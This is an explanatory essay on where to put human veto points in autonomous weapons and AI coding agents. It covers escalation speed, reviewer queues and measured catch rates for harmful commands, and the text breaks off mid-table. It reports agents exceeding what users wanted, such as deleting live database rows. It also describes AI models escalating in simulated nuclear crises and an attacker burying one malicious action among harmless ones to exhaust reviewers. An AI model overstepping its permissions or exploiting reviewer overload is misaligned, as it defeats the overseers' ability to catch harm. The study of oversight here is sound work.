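# Human veto points and the speed of escalation in mixed human–AI systems

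## Approving, monitoring and auditing: the three places for a human veto

A veto point is a stage in a process where a person can stop an action or let it proceed. Designers of autonomous systems, such as those that fire weapons, trade shares or run commands on a computer, have to decide whether to put one before each action, during it, or only afterwards. The choice matters most when the system faces an opponent that responds, because a harsh response invites a harsher one. No known study has varied only the position of the veto and measured how fast such an exchange escalates. The evidence therefore has to come from related fields, including research on people who supervise machines, the history of trading halts, and wargames.

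Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. One state uses software that tracks the rival's boats and responds to each move by jamming a boat's radio link, ramming the boat or sinking it. The software takes five seconds to choose a response. The rival has similar software.

In an approval design, usually called "human in the loop", the machine cannot act until a person agrees. For example, a rival boat crosses a line, the software proposes jamming its radio link, and a duty officer studies the map for forty seconds before agreeing. The link keeps working until then. If the officer refuses or has left the room, the software does not jam it.

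In a monitoring design, or "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person interrupts. The officer has a screen and a stop button, and jamming starts five seconds after the crossing. If both machines answer every move with a harsher one, the rival's machine orders ramming at ten seconds and the officer's machine orders sinking at fifteen. An officer who needs forty seconds to understand the situation will be too late to stop that order.

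In an audit design, or "human out of the loop", a person reviews the machine's actions only afterward. For example, an officer reads the log in the morning, learns that the software sank a boat overnight, and tightens its rules for the next night. The officer had no veto over the sinking, because an auditor can only reverse what is still reversible and prevent a repeat.

### Terms for speed and damage

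Escalation is a series of acts, each of which raises the stakes or harm and makes a further raise more likely. A single brutal act is not escalation, and neither is a long exchange of equal blows. Escalation speed is the number of upward steps per unit of time. Without human intervention, the two machines in the strait escalate at twelve steps a minute.

Reversibility means how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo the effects of an act. An officer can switch off jamming and restore the link, though the rival will remember it, but sinking a boat is irreversible. The reaction window is the time after a harmful act starts during which someone can still stop or undo it. A boat that takes four seconds to reach and ram its target leaves a four-second window, while a torpedo that nobody can recall leaves none.

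A monitor has to notice an act, decide whether to stop it and press the button, all within the reaction window. An approver doesn't need a reaction window because the veto comes before the act begins. How well a reviewer performs in either role is a separate matter, usually measured by the catch rate, which is the share of harmful acts that the reviewer, human or machine, blocks.

### Gates and switches

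The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position, which is a poor guide to what that person can stop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead sort designs by the person's causal role, testing whether the system would still produce a decision if the person did nothing.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate a decision without that person's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run generates a decision, but in some possible run that person intervenes to prevent, modify or override the decision or the process itself. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. A gate is necessary for every decision the system makes, while a switch is necessary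 only for the decisions that the person changes.

They then divide the people on the loop by timing. A synchronous monitor can intervene before a decision takes effect. An asynchronous one reads daily logs or weekly reports and can change only how the system behaves later. This second person is the auditor of the strait, so Baum and Laux put "on the loop" someone whom military writers would probably place outside it. Elapsed time does not settle the matter for them. If an organisation holds its decisions back until a weekly review, the reviewer still counts as synchronous, only slow. (If release requires the reviewer's signature, their own definition makes that reviewer a gate.)

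Baum and Laux also describe an anticipatory mode, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them based on what it does. A circuit breaker, which automatically halts activity that crosses a preset threshold, fits this mode as long as someone can still adjust the threshold. They suggest that this mode may remain workable when AI agents act too fast for anyone to correct them in the moment. This is a conjecture, since their paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of how people perform in any of these positions.

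### The Pentagon's categories

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that must let the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which comes close to specifying a reaction window. The department dropped the word "human" before "operator" in 2023, but as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, it also defined an operator as a person.

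Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, matches "in the loop" roughly with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. Put together with the causal test, the correspondence looks like this:

| Design | If the person does nothing | What the person can still stop | Baum and Laux's term | Nearest Pentagon category |
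|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No act | The act, before it starts | In the loop (gate) | Semi-autonomous |
| Monitoring | The act goes ahead | Whatever the reaction window allows | On the loop, synchronous (switch) | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Audit | The act is already over | Repeats, and effects that are reversible | On the loop, asynchronous | Autonomous, without an override |

The match is only approximate, as the top row shows. A semi-autonomous weapon may choose when to fire, and the category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch. The operator must approve the target but may have no control over anything that follows. Approval therefore ensures a human decision at the start but doesn't make the action any more reversible.

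The directive also does not require approval of each engagement. The department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need the agreement of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials can veto the weapon, but not each of its shots. Operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases or crewed vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from the senior review. The department therefore accepts monitoring most readily where attacks leave the least time for approval. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or obtain further operator input, so even a monitored weapon needs permission to continue beyond those limits.

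All this may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive. No revised text appears to be public.

The origin of the phrase "human in the loop" is unclear. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* attributes a 2012 definition to the Defense Department. But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS before the 2023 revision, says the phrase never appears in the department's policy. The 2023 rules do not use it either. Nuclear-armed states that promise to keep a human in the loop can therefore each interpret that promise in their own way.

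### Hard cases

An officer in the strait who approves every proposal is in the loop by the causal definition, because the boats would sit idle without the click. But the officer's catch rate is zero, so the click protects nobody unless the short delay it adds does some good. Baum and Laux therefore don't call such a person an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the process consciously, and to intervene where that would substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They conclude that a capable monitor can offer more protection than a perfunctory approver, and they apply this distinction to European law. On their reading, data-protection rules against decisions "based solely on automated processing" depend only on whether a person was present, while the EU's AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

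Few officers intend to approve everything, but automation bias can lead even a conscientious one to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, and it can affect a reviewer from the first request. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up, takes longer to develop.

A monitor may watch a system and decide not to intervene. If the system needed the monitor's endorsement to proceed, the monitor was in fact an approver. If it did not, Baum and Laux hold that the watching made no causal difference to that decision, which would have gone through anyway. The watching still mattered, because the monitor would have stopped a bad decision. But a log of an uneventful night looks the same whether the monitor was alert or asleep. To find out whether a monitor is alert, an organisation must run a test with a planted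 fault or wait for a real one.

Timeouts are easier to misread, because they can look like approval designs. Suppose the screen offers "approve" and "refuse", and the software goes ahead if the officer has pressed neither after fifteen seconds. The scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 gives the two designs adjacent levels: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that these levels differ in kind, since if the human does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. A timeout still has one advantage over an ordinary stop button, which is that the human can veto the act before it begins, so the veto works even for a torpedo that can't be recalled after launch.

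The value of this veto depends on the load. If ten proposals arrive together and the officer needs five seconds to judge each one, the officer reads three before the countdown ends and the other seven go ahead unread. A wary officer could refuse all ten first and consider them afterwards, which restores something like a gate but also blocks sound actions. The same screen and countdown would have been a gate from the start if the designers had made silence count as refusal.

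The hardest case is a person who approves a plan but not its steps. Our officer might authorise the software at dusk to keep the rival out of the strait until morning. Whether that officer is in the loop depends on which process we count. Baum and Laux show this with a self-driving car, where the driver has a different veto over each of three processes. The car needs the driver's approval to change lanes, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is a switch for rerouting. It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so a person can at most adjust the braking thresholds beforehand.

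The Pentagon's "specific target group" is an attempt to limit how much a single approval can cover. The term includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security tests this limit with a hypothetical drone swarm that a brigade launches against a formation sighted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition leaves open whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for what followed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) treats the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a person who approves the final shot may have had no say over how software found and ranked the targets.

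This is the case to worry about for escalation, because the danger in an exchange comes from how each step relates to the next. A person who approved the plan at dusk never considered the third step, because the rival's second step had not happened yet.

### Labels and the vetoes behind them

A label can understate the human veto as well as overstate it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which makes the veto an approval step. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone may be the opposite case. Its manufacturer says precision strikes are fully carried out by a human operator, but a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's possible use in Libya without a data link to its operator. The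 manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. In both cases, the drone's abilities show little about the human veto, which depends on how people operated the drone in the field.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the loop metaphor for the AI decision systems now in use. They accept it for robots under remote human supervision and for systems that go on learning from human feedback. In decision systems, they argue, it confuses control loops with information loops, which earlier engineers kept apart. A control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machinery, and a person inside it can change what the machinery does. A person in an information loop, like someone whose colleague keeps them "in the loop", hears about things but isn't expected to act. A company can put a reviewer in an information loop and let the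 public imagine a control loop. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. They also see a legal incentive for it, because a draft EU liability law, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to claim that one did.

They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI performed worse overall than the better of the two alone. This undercuts the assumption that adding a person always helps, but it is weaker evidence about vetoes, because doing a task well and refusing a harmful act are different skills.

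Wilson and colleagues say that decision systems contain no real loop, because a decision does not normally flow back to the sources of the information behind it. That seems right for software that scores loan applications, but it does not hold for escalation. In the strait, the software acts on the rival, the rival responds, and the response becomes the next input, which is a loop in the engineers' full sense. Wilson and colleagues' objection to the label still holds. They want to know who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether it has any effect, and the term "human on the loop" doesn't specify any of this. An officer described that way might have four seconds to intervene or forty, and one boat on the screen or thirty.

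## How a human delay changes the pace of an exchange

A human veto point can slow escalation by refusal or by delay. When an officer refuses a harmful proposal, the exchange has one less step. Even if the officer approves everything, the software has to wait for each approval, and so does a rival that responds move for move. Only experiments can establish how often people refuse. The effect of delay can mostly be calculated, but the calculation relies on assumptions that often fail.

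### A ladder of ten rungs

The following model uses round numbers for illustration, not measurements. Two sides take turns acting, and each exchange, made up of an act and a reply, takes the conflict up one rung of a ten-rung ladder. A step therefore takes two acts, rather than one as in the strait. A machine needs 1 second to reply, a person needs 60 seconds to approve a reply, and nobody ever refuses.

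| Arrangement | Seconds per rung | Seconds to the top | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on both sides | 122 | 1,220 | Refuse any step by their own side |
| Approval on one side | 62 | 620 | Refuse any step by that side |
| Monitoring, with 90 seconds to react | 2 | 20 | Press stop 70 seconds too late |
| Audit | 2 | 20 | Read the log afterwards |

In general, let m₁ and m₂ be the two machines' reply times, h₁ and h₂ the approval times (zero on a side without approval), and N the number of rungs. Then:

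- time per rung: c = m₁ + m₂ + h₁ + h₂
- time to the top: T = N × c
- escalation speed: 1/c

Adding one human approval of length h to an exchange between two machines slows it by a factor of 1 + h/(m₁ + m₂), which here is 31. A second approver on the other side adds another 600 seconds but only about halves the remaining speed. So a state that cannot persuade its rival to keep a human in the loop gets most of the proportional slowdown from its own approval step, provided the rival waits for its replies.

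A monitor who needs r seconds to react is in time only if r is less than N × c, where N is the number of rungs on the escalation ladder and c is the number of seconds each rung takes. If the monitor needs 90 seconds and each rung takes 2, the ladder must have more than 45 rungs. But if the rival has an approval step that raises the time per rung to 62 seconds, the same monitor can stop the conflict after one rung. An approval step on one side can therefore make monitoring workable on the other.

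All four arrangements still reach the top of the ladder, and a timer that held back each reply for 60 seconds would slow the climb exactly as much as the officer does. The extra ten minutes are useful only if somebody uses them, for example to telephone the rival. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a paper on autonomous weapons and nuclear risk, argues similarly that faster weapons threaten the "security of time" if sustained thought makes countries more likely to back away from nuclear war. It also allows that autonomous systems could help countries buy time. In the model, however, the ten minutes come as ten separate one-minute delays, and the officer uses each one to consider the proposal at hand, so someone else would have to do the sustained thinking.

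A slow exchange can still escalate a long way when nobody is watching. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post by the biologist Michael Eisen archived in the AI Incident Database, describes how two Amazon sellers' programs priced the same out-of-print textbook. Once a day, one program set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and some hours later the other set its price to 1.270589 times the new one. Each round raised the price by about 27%, until it peaked at the figure in the title. Somebody then noticed, and the next day the first seller's copy cost $106.23. Starting from an ordinary price of about $135, the same rules would have taken some fifty days to reach the peak. Either seller could have intervened on any of those days, but the programs did not need anyone's agreement to continue.

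### The argument in four premises

The argument that approval slows escalation runs as follows:

1. People decide more slowly than machines.
2. Their deciding time enters every cycle of the exchange.
3. They refuse some of the harmful steps.
4. The rival does not exploit the delay.

Therefore, approval slows escalation.

The model supports the inference from premises 1, 2 and 4 to a slower exchange, and it shows how large the effect would be. It cannot show that those premises are true, because it assumes them. It does not use premise 3. Approval slows escalation even without any refusals, but refusals might stop it at a lower level. All four premises need outside evidence.

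### How much slower people are

Reports on military software are consistent with premise 1, although they contain aims and warnings rather than timings. Tucker (2026) described one aim in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses had told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

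The gap is narrower in some other work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on records of Claude Code, a program in which the company's AI writes and runs software for a user. The median turn, from when the AI started work until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. If both machines in the model took that long, the unapproved climb would last 900 seconds and one 60-second approval step would stretch it to 1,500, a slowdown factor of about 1.7 instead of 31. This factor probably understates the effect of approving individual commands, since one turn can contain many of them.

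An organisation with fast machines can also be slow to act. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that cyber operations run more slowly than their fastest parts because people and bureaucracies have to decide what the operation is for. Even full delegation to superhuman machines might not remove that delay, since somebody would still have to find out what the various people in charge want. On this view, m in the model is small for a single reply but can be large for a campaign.

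### Steps that skip the person

Premise 2 fails whenever the software may act without approval. If only a fraction a of one side's replies needs approval, the average time per rung falls to m₁ + m₂ + a × h. With one reply in ten going to the officer, the conflict reaches the top in 80 seconds, still too soon for the monitor, who needs 90. Approving a plan at dusk is worse, because the officer's 60 seconds pass before the exchange begins and so don't slow it.

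People who work with AI agents often remove their own approval step. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure was over 40% by a user's 750th session. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the prompts by default, on several of its plans, with an automated check that takes no human time unless it blocks something.

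These users were not necessarily careless. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that some had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be sensible for an assistant that edits files, but in a two-sided exchange it removes the delay a monitor depends on. Software developers face no opponent, and a navy can forbid its officers to switch off the prompts, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the habit would be in a crisis. They do show that building in an approval step does not guarantee a human delay.

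### A rival that does not wait

In the model, the two sides take turns, and the approval step slows the rival only because the rival waits for an answer. If the rival's software instead acted every two seconds whatever the other side did, it would take ten steps in 20 seconds, while the officer was still reading the first proposal. The approval step would then slow only the officer's own side.

The delay also makes the officer's decision out of date. By the time the officer approves a response to the rival's first move, 60 seconds later, the rival has made thirty moves. Checking the proposal against the new situation takes more time, during which the situation changes again. An approval step is most effective at slowing an exchange when each side needs to see the other's move before choosing its own, and least effective against an attack planned in advance.

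Whether rivals would exploit a known delay depends on strategy. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that an organisation may delegate its decisions to machines merely because it fears a rival will do the same. Time pressure may change both what each side chooses and how fast it chooses. In the simulated nuclear crises that AI models played in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), one model's median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war.

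### When requests outrun the reviewer

The model's 60-second delay holds only if the officer is free when a proposal arrives. This is true with a single rival who waits for each reply, since there is never more than one proposal pending. If the same officer oversees ten boats in ten separate exchanges, each proposal waits behind the other nine, so each exchange climbs one rung every 600 seconds and takes about 100 minutes to reach the top. As long as the rivals wait and the officer still spends 60 seconds on each proposal, overload slows escalation further, but it delays sound defensive acts just as much.

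If requests arrive regardless of whether anyone has answered the last one, the queue can grow without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply standard queueing theory to people who review AI output. For one reviewer and randomly timed arrivals, their formula for the average wait before a review starts is:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s

Here s is the average review time, and ρ is s divided by the average gap between requests, which is the share of the reviewer's time that the work demands. Variation in review times is measured by v, their variance divided by the square of their average. If every review takes exactly 60 seconds and a request arrives every 75 seconds on average, the wait is two minutes. If the average gap between requests falls to 63 seconds, the wait rises to ten minutes, and at 60 seconds or less it grows without bound. If review times vary enough that v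 equals 1, the two finite waits double.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, reached this limit in 2026. In *The pressure* (2026), its founder Daniel Stenberg wrote that more than one security report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were also longer and better than before, so the team could not simply dismiss them. Stenberg spent almost every working day verifying claims, writing fixes and drafting public advisories, and saw that the backlog would grow unless the team handled reports about as fast as they arrived. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), he contrasted an almost unlimited supply of people who can find problems with a few overloaded maintainers. He asked reporters to open with a short explanation written by a human and to include code that reproduces the fault, both of which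 shorten each review. He also suggested that people with several findings might pace them.

According to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*, the project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. The reviewers closed the queue rather than lower their standards. When an AI system needs human approval to act, closing the queue stops it from acting, which is usually the safer failure. At curl, closing the queue left any undiscovered flaws in the software, because the queue held warnings rather than proposed actions.

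### Hastier judging

Reviewers can also keep up by spending less time on each request. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that this is the rational response to congestion. They write the chance of missing an error after r hours of checking as p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr), where p₀ is the chance with no checking, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the check, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before, and it delays more work when more tasks are waiting. A reviewer who minimises the combined harm from missed errors and delay therefore checks only the riskier items and spends less time even on those. Some of the missed errors come back later as repair work and lengthen the queue. Something similar could happen in an escalating exchange, where a harmful act that the officer misses provokes a reply, and the reply leads to another request.

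This is theory, and the closest experiment suggests a different response. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) had volunteers label objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not by reading off details such as speed and altitude and following a decision tree. Each two-minute round contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the system labelled any objects they hadn't labelled roughly by coin flip. The measured hit and false-alarm rates were within 0.1 of those predicted by a very simple model, in which a person takes 12 seconds per object, judges at most ten in a round and never gets to the rest.

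Following the tree correctly identifies 87% of hostile objects and mislabels 4.6% of the others. With 15 objects, the 12-second model implies that these rates become about 75% and 20%, entirely because five objects are classified by coin flip rather than judged. In this model, people keep the same pace under load and leave the surplus unjudged. The system's design then determines what happens to the surplus, since strict approval blocks those acts and a timeout lets them all go ahead.

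The result does not rule out that people judged more hastily. A margin of 0.1 is nearly as large as the predicted fall in hits, so some of that fall could come from people skipping branches of the tree. Kaza and colleagues analyzed only 18 of 28 participants, excluding anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, and the volunteers could rest between rounds, so approval fatigue had little chance to develop.

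There are signs that people get worse at reviewing the longer they do it. In a test that Anthropic ran, paid software testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a browser game about approving an AI agent's commands missed more threats towards the end of a run. Its author suspects that the clock running out may be partly responsible and warns that the report is not an academic study.

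Accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza describe hasty approval of large numbers of targets. The Conversation cited an anonymous source who had told +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, of spending "20 seconds for each target" that a machine had proposed. Fortune (2024) reported claims that the target list had at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers said they spent only seconds on each name because the list was so long and most people on it were of low importance. Reviewing a list of that size would take one person more than 600 hours at 60 seconds per name, and about 200 hours at 20 seconds. Fortune could not verify the accounts, and the Israeli military says that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the accounts are accurate, the number of targets both shortened the delay and weakened the judgement. In the ladder model, a 20-second approval on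 one side shortens the climb from 620 seconds to 220.

### Rationing attention

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews (the capacity), then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. A guard scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and referred those above a threshold to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy referred 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while referring everything let through 57%. With a capacity of 50, the best share to refer rose to 72%.

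Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no people took part. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the direction is plausible wherever attention declines with load. Kaza and colleagues offer some evidence from human participants that choosing the requests well helps. In their second experiment, with 14 valid participants, software referred the objects on which a human judgement would most reduce the penalty for errors, and it rarely referred more than nine out of thirty. The penalty was lower than when the software referred seven at random.

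*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, while automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. The proposal is untested, but it is the right kind of rule for an approval design because it preserves the time reviewers need to judge each request.

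Pausing some of the boats works less well when an opponent controls the volume of actions, because a commander can pause only their own side's boats. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind fifty harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time. Under a policy that sent only 26%, the reviewer had enough attention left to catch it, until the attacker added roughly fifty more harmless actions.

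## Approval before each act: how often people refuse a harmful step

In the ladder model, the officer considered each proposal for a minute and then approved it. An approval design is more useful if the officer sometimes refuses, and how much more depends on the officer's catch rate, the share of harmful proposals refused. Researchers have measured something close to this rate in simulated cockpits, aircraft-recognition tests and software work. None of their experiments includes an opponent who responds, so they show how often people refuse a bad proposal but not how far an exchange would escalate.

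### Following the computer in a simulated cockpit

Research on automation bias grew out of aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, each a little over eight minutes long. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a point on the map, which happened 100 times in all.

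Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and six times it made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call such a miss an omission error, and it is mainly a danger for monitors, who have to notice trouble unprompted. Approvers risk a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Since the aid could not press the buttons itself, the students were in effect approving its recommendations, and they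 rejected about 35% of the wrong ones.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about "seductively comforting displays". But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. That makes the aid worthwhile if all errors are equally serious. In an escalating exchange, one wrong act can do more harm than many right ones prevent, so a better average may not be reassuring.

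Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, and telling students they must check each one made no difference to either kind of error. Explaining that people over-rely on such aids, and how the two kinds of error arise, cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, raising the catch rate from 36% to 57%, but left omission errors unchanged. A rule requiring two officers to approve each act might therefore add less protection than it seems to, at least if both watch the same screen.

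Another of Skitka's studies suggests why people follow bad recommendations. Seventy students read about an aircraft with engine trouble. The computer indicated a fault in one engine, and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. When told how reliable each source was, the students generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and trusting the computer anyway. Later experiments suggest that both happen, and that some people look at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

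Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought these errors together in a single model based on attention. They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An officer who approves proposals while running a ship is in that position, as is a programmer who approves commands while writing code.

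### Aircraft recognition in nine countries

Most early experiments used small American samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a national security task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had either seven or ten seconds to judge from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

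People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. In the statistical model, they switched after its advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for participants with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had done well in practice rounds also switched less. Switching is correct when the advice is right, so these figures measure reliance rather than bias. The differences are modest, so choosing reviewers who know about AI would probably help only a little.

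In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, when the AI was wrong the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases and the public in 18%. These switches made up 3.9% and 9.0% of all the easier rounds, including those with correct advice. Both groups failed to follow correct advice much more often, in about 45% of all the easier rounds, though some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

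The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but Kahn and colleagues did not test that directly, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Both groups resisted wrong advice much better than the students in the cockpit, probably partly because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Another likely reason is that the advice was often wrong, whereas about 94% of the cockpit aid's recommendations were right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

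In practice, as in a cockpit, the reviewer usually sees the machine's proposal first, and nearly every proposal is sound. As the software improves, reviewers may therefore become worse at catching its remaining errors.

### One dangerous command among many

The drop in catch rate mentioned earlier, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

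The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI classifier that checks commands in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Unlike the testers' catch rate, the classifier's did not change with session length.

These figures imply that a person and the classifier, each with a veto, would together have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The human second opinion added very little because the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. People caught only 5% of those 116 commands, compared with 15% of the ones the classifier blocked.

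The study's limits could bias the human figure in either direction. The testers were not protecting their own code and faced no penalty for approving quickly. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a programmer late in the day. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when that command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, some of the apparent fatigue may be a difference between people.

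The comparison with the classifier should also account for how often it blocks ordinary actions, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reported that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to check high-stakes changes themselves.

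Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use, and took this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all prompts.

A comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

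Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in their work or experience. Flagged sessions are also an unusual sample, so the 6.3% doesn't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. All of this evidence comes from a company justifying a change to its own product, and the company says the change also helps customers get more work done. The gap in the controlled study is too large to dismiss because of these doubts, but the human rate of 13.6% may not hold elsewhere.

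In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task. They blocked about 60%, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different tasks and different harmful actions, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Still, the results show that designers can't assume a single catch rate for human approval.

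### How many harmful steps get through

Suppose a reviewer blocks each harmful step with probability c, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that exactly k harmful steps pass before the first block is (1 − c)^k × c. Averaging over all values of k gives:

expected harmful steps before the first block = (1 − c)/c

At the testers' overall blocking rate of 13.6%, about 6.4 harmful steps pass on average before the first block. At a rate of 5%, the average is 19, and at the classifier's 89%, it is 0.12, or about one harmful step passed for every eight blocked.

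When one side requires approval, its officer sees ten proposals on the way up the ten-rung ladder. If the officer's decisions are again independent, every step is harmful, and a single refusal ends the climb, the exchange reaches the top with probability (1 − c)^10. The last column of the table instead assumes that a reviewer who misses one step in an exchange will miss them all.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Average steps before the first block | Chance of reaching the top, if decisions are independent | Chance, if one miss means ten |
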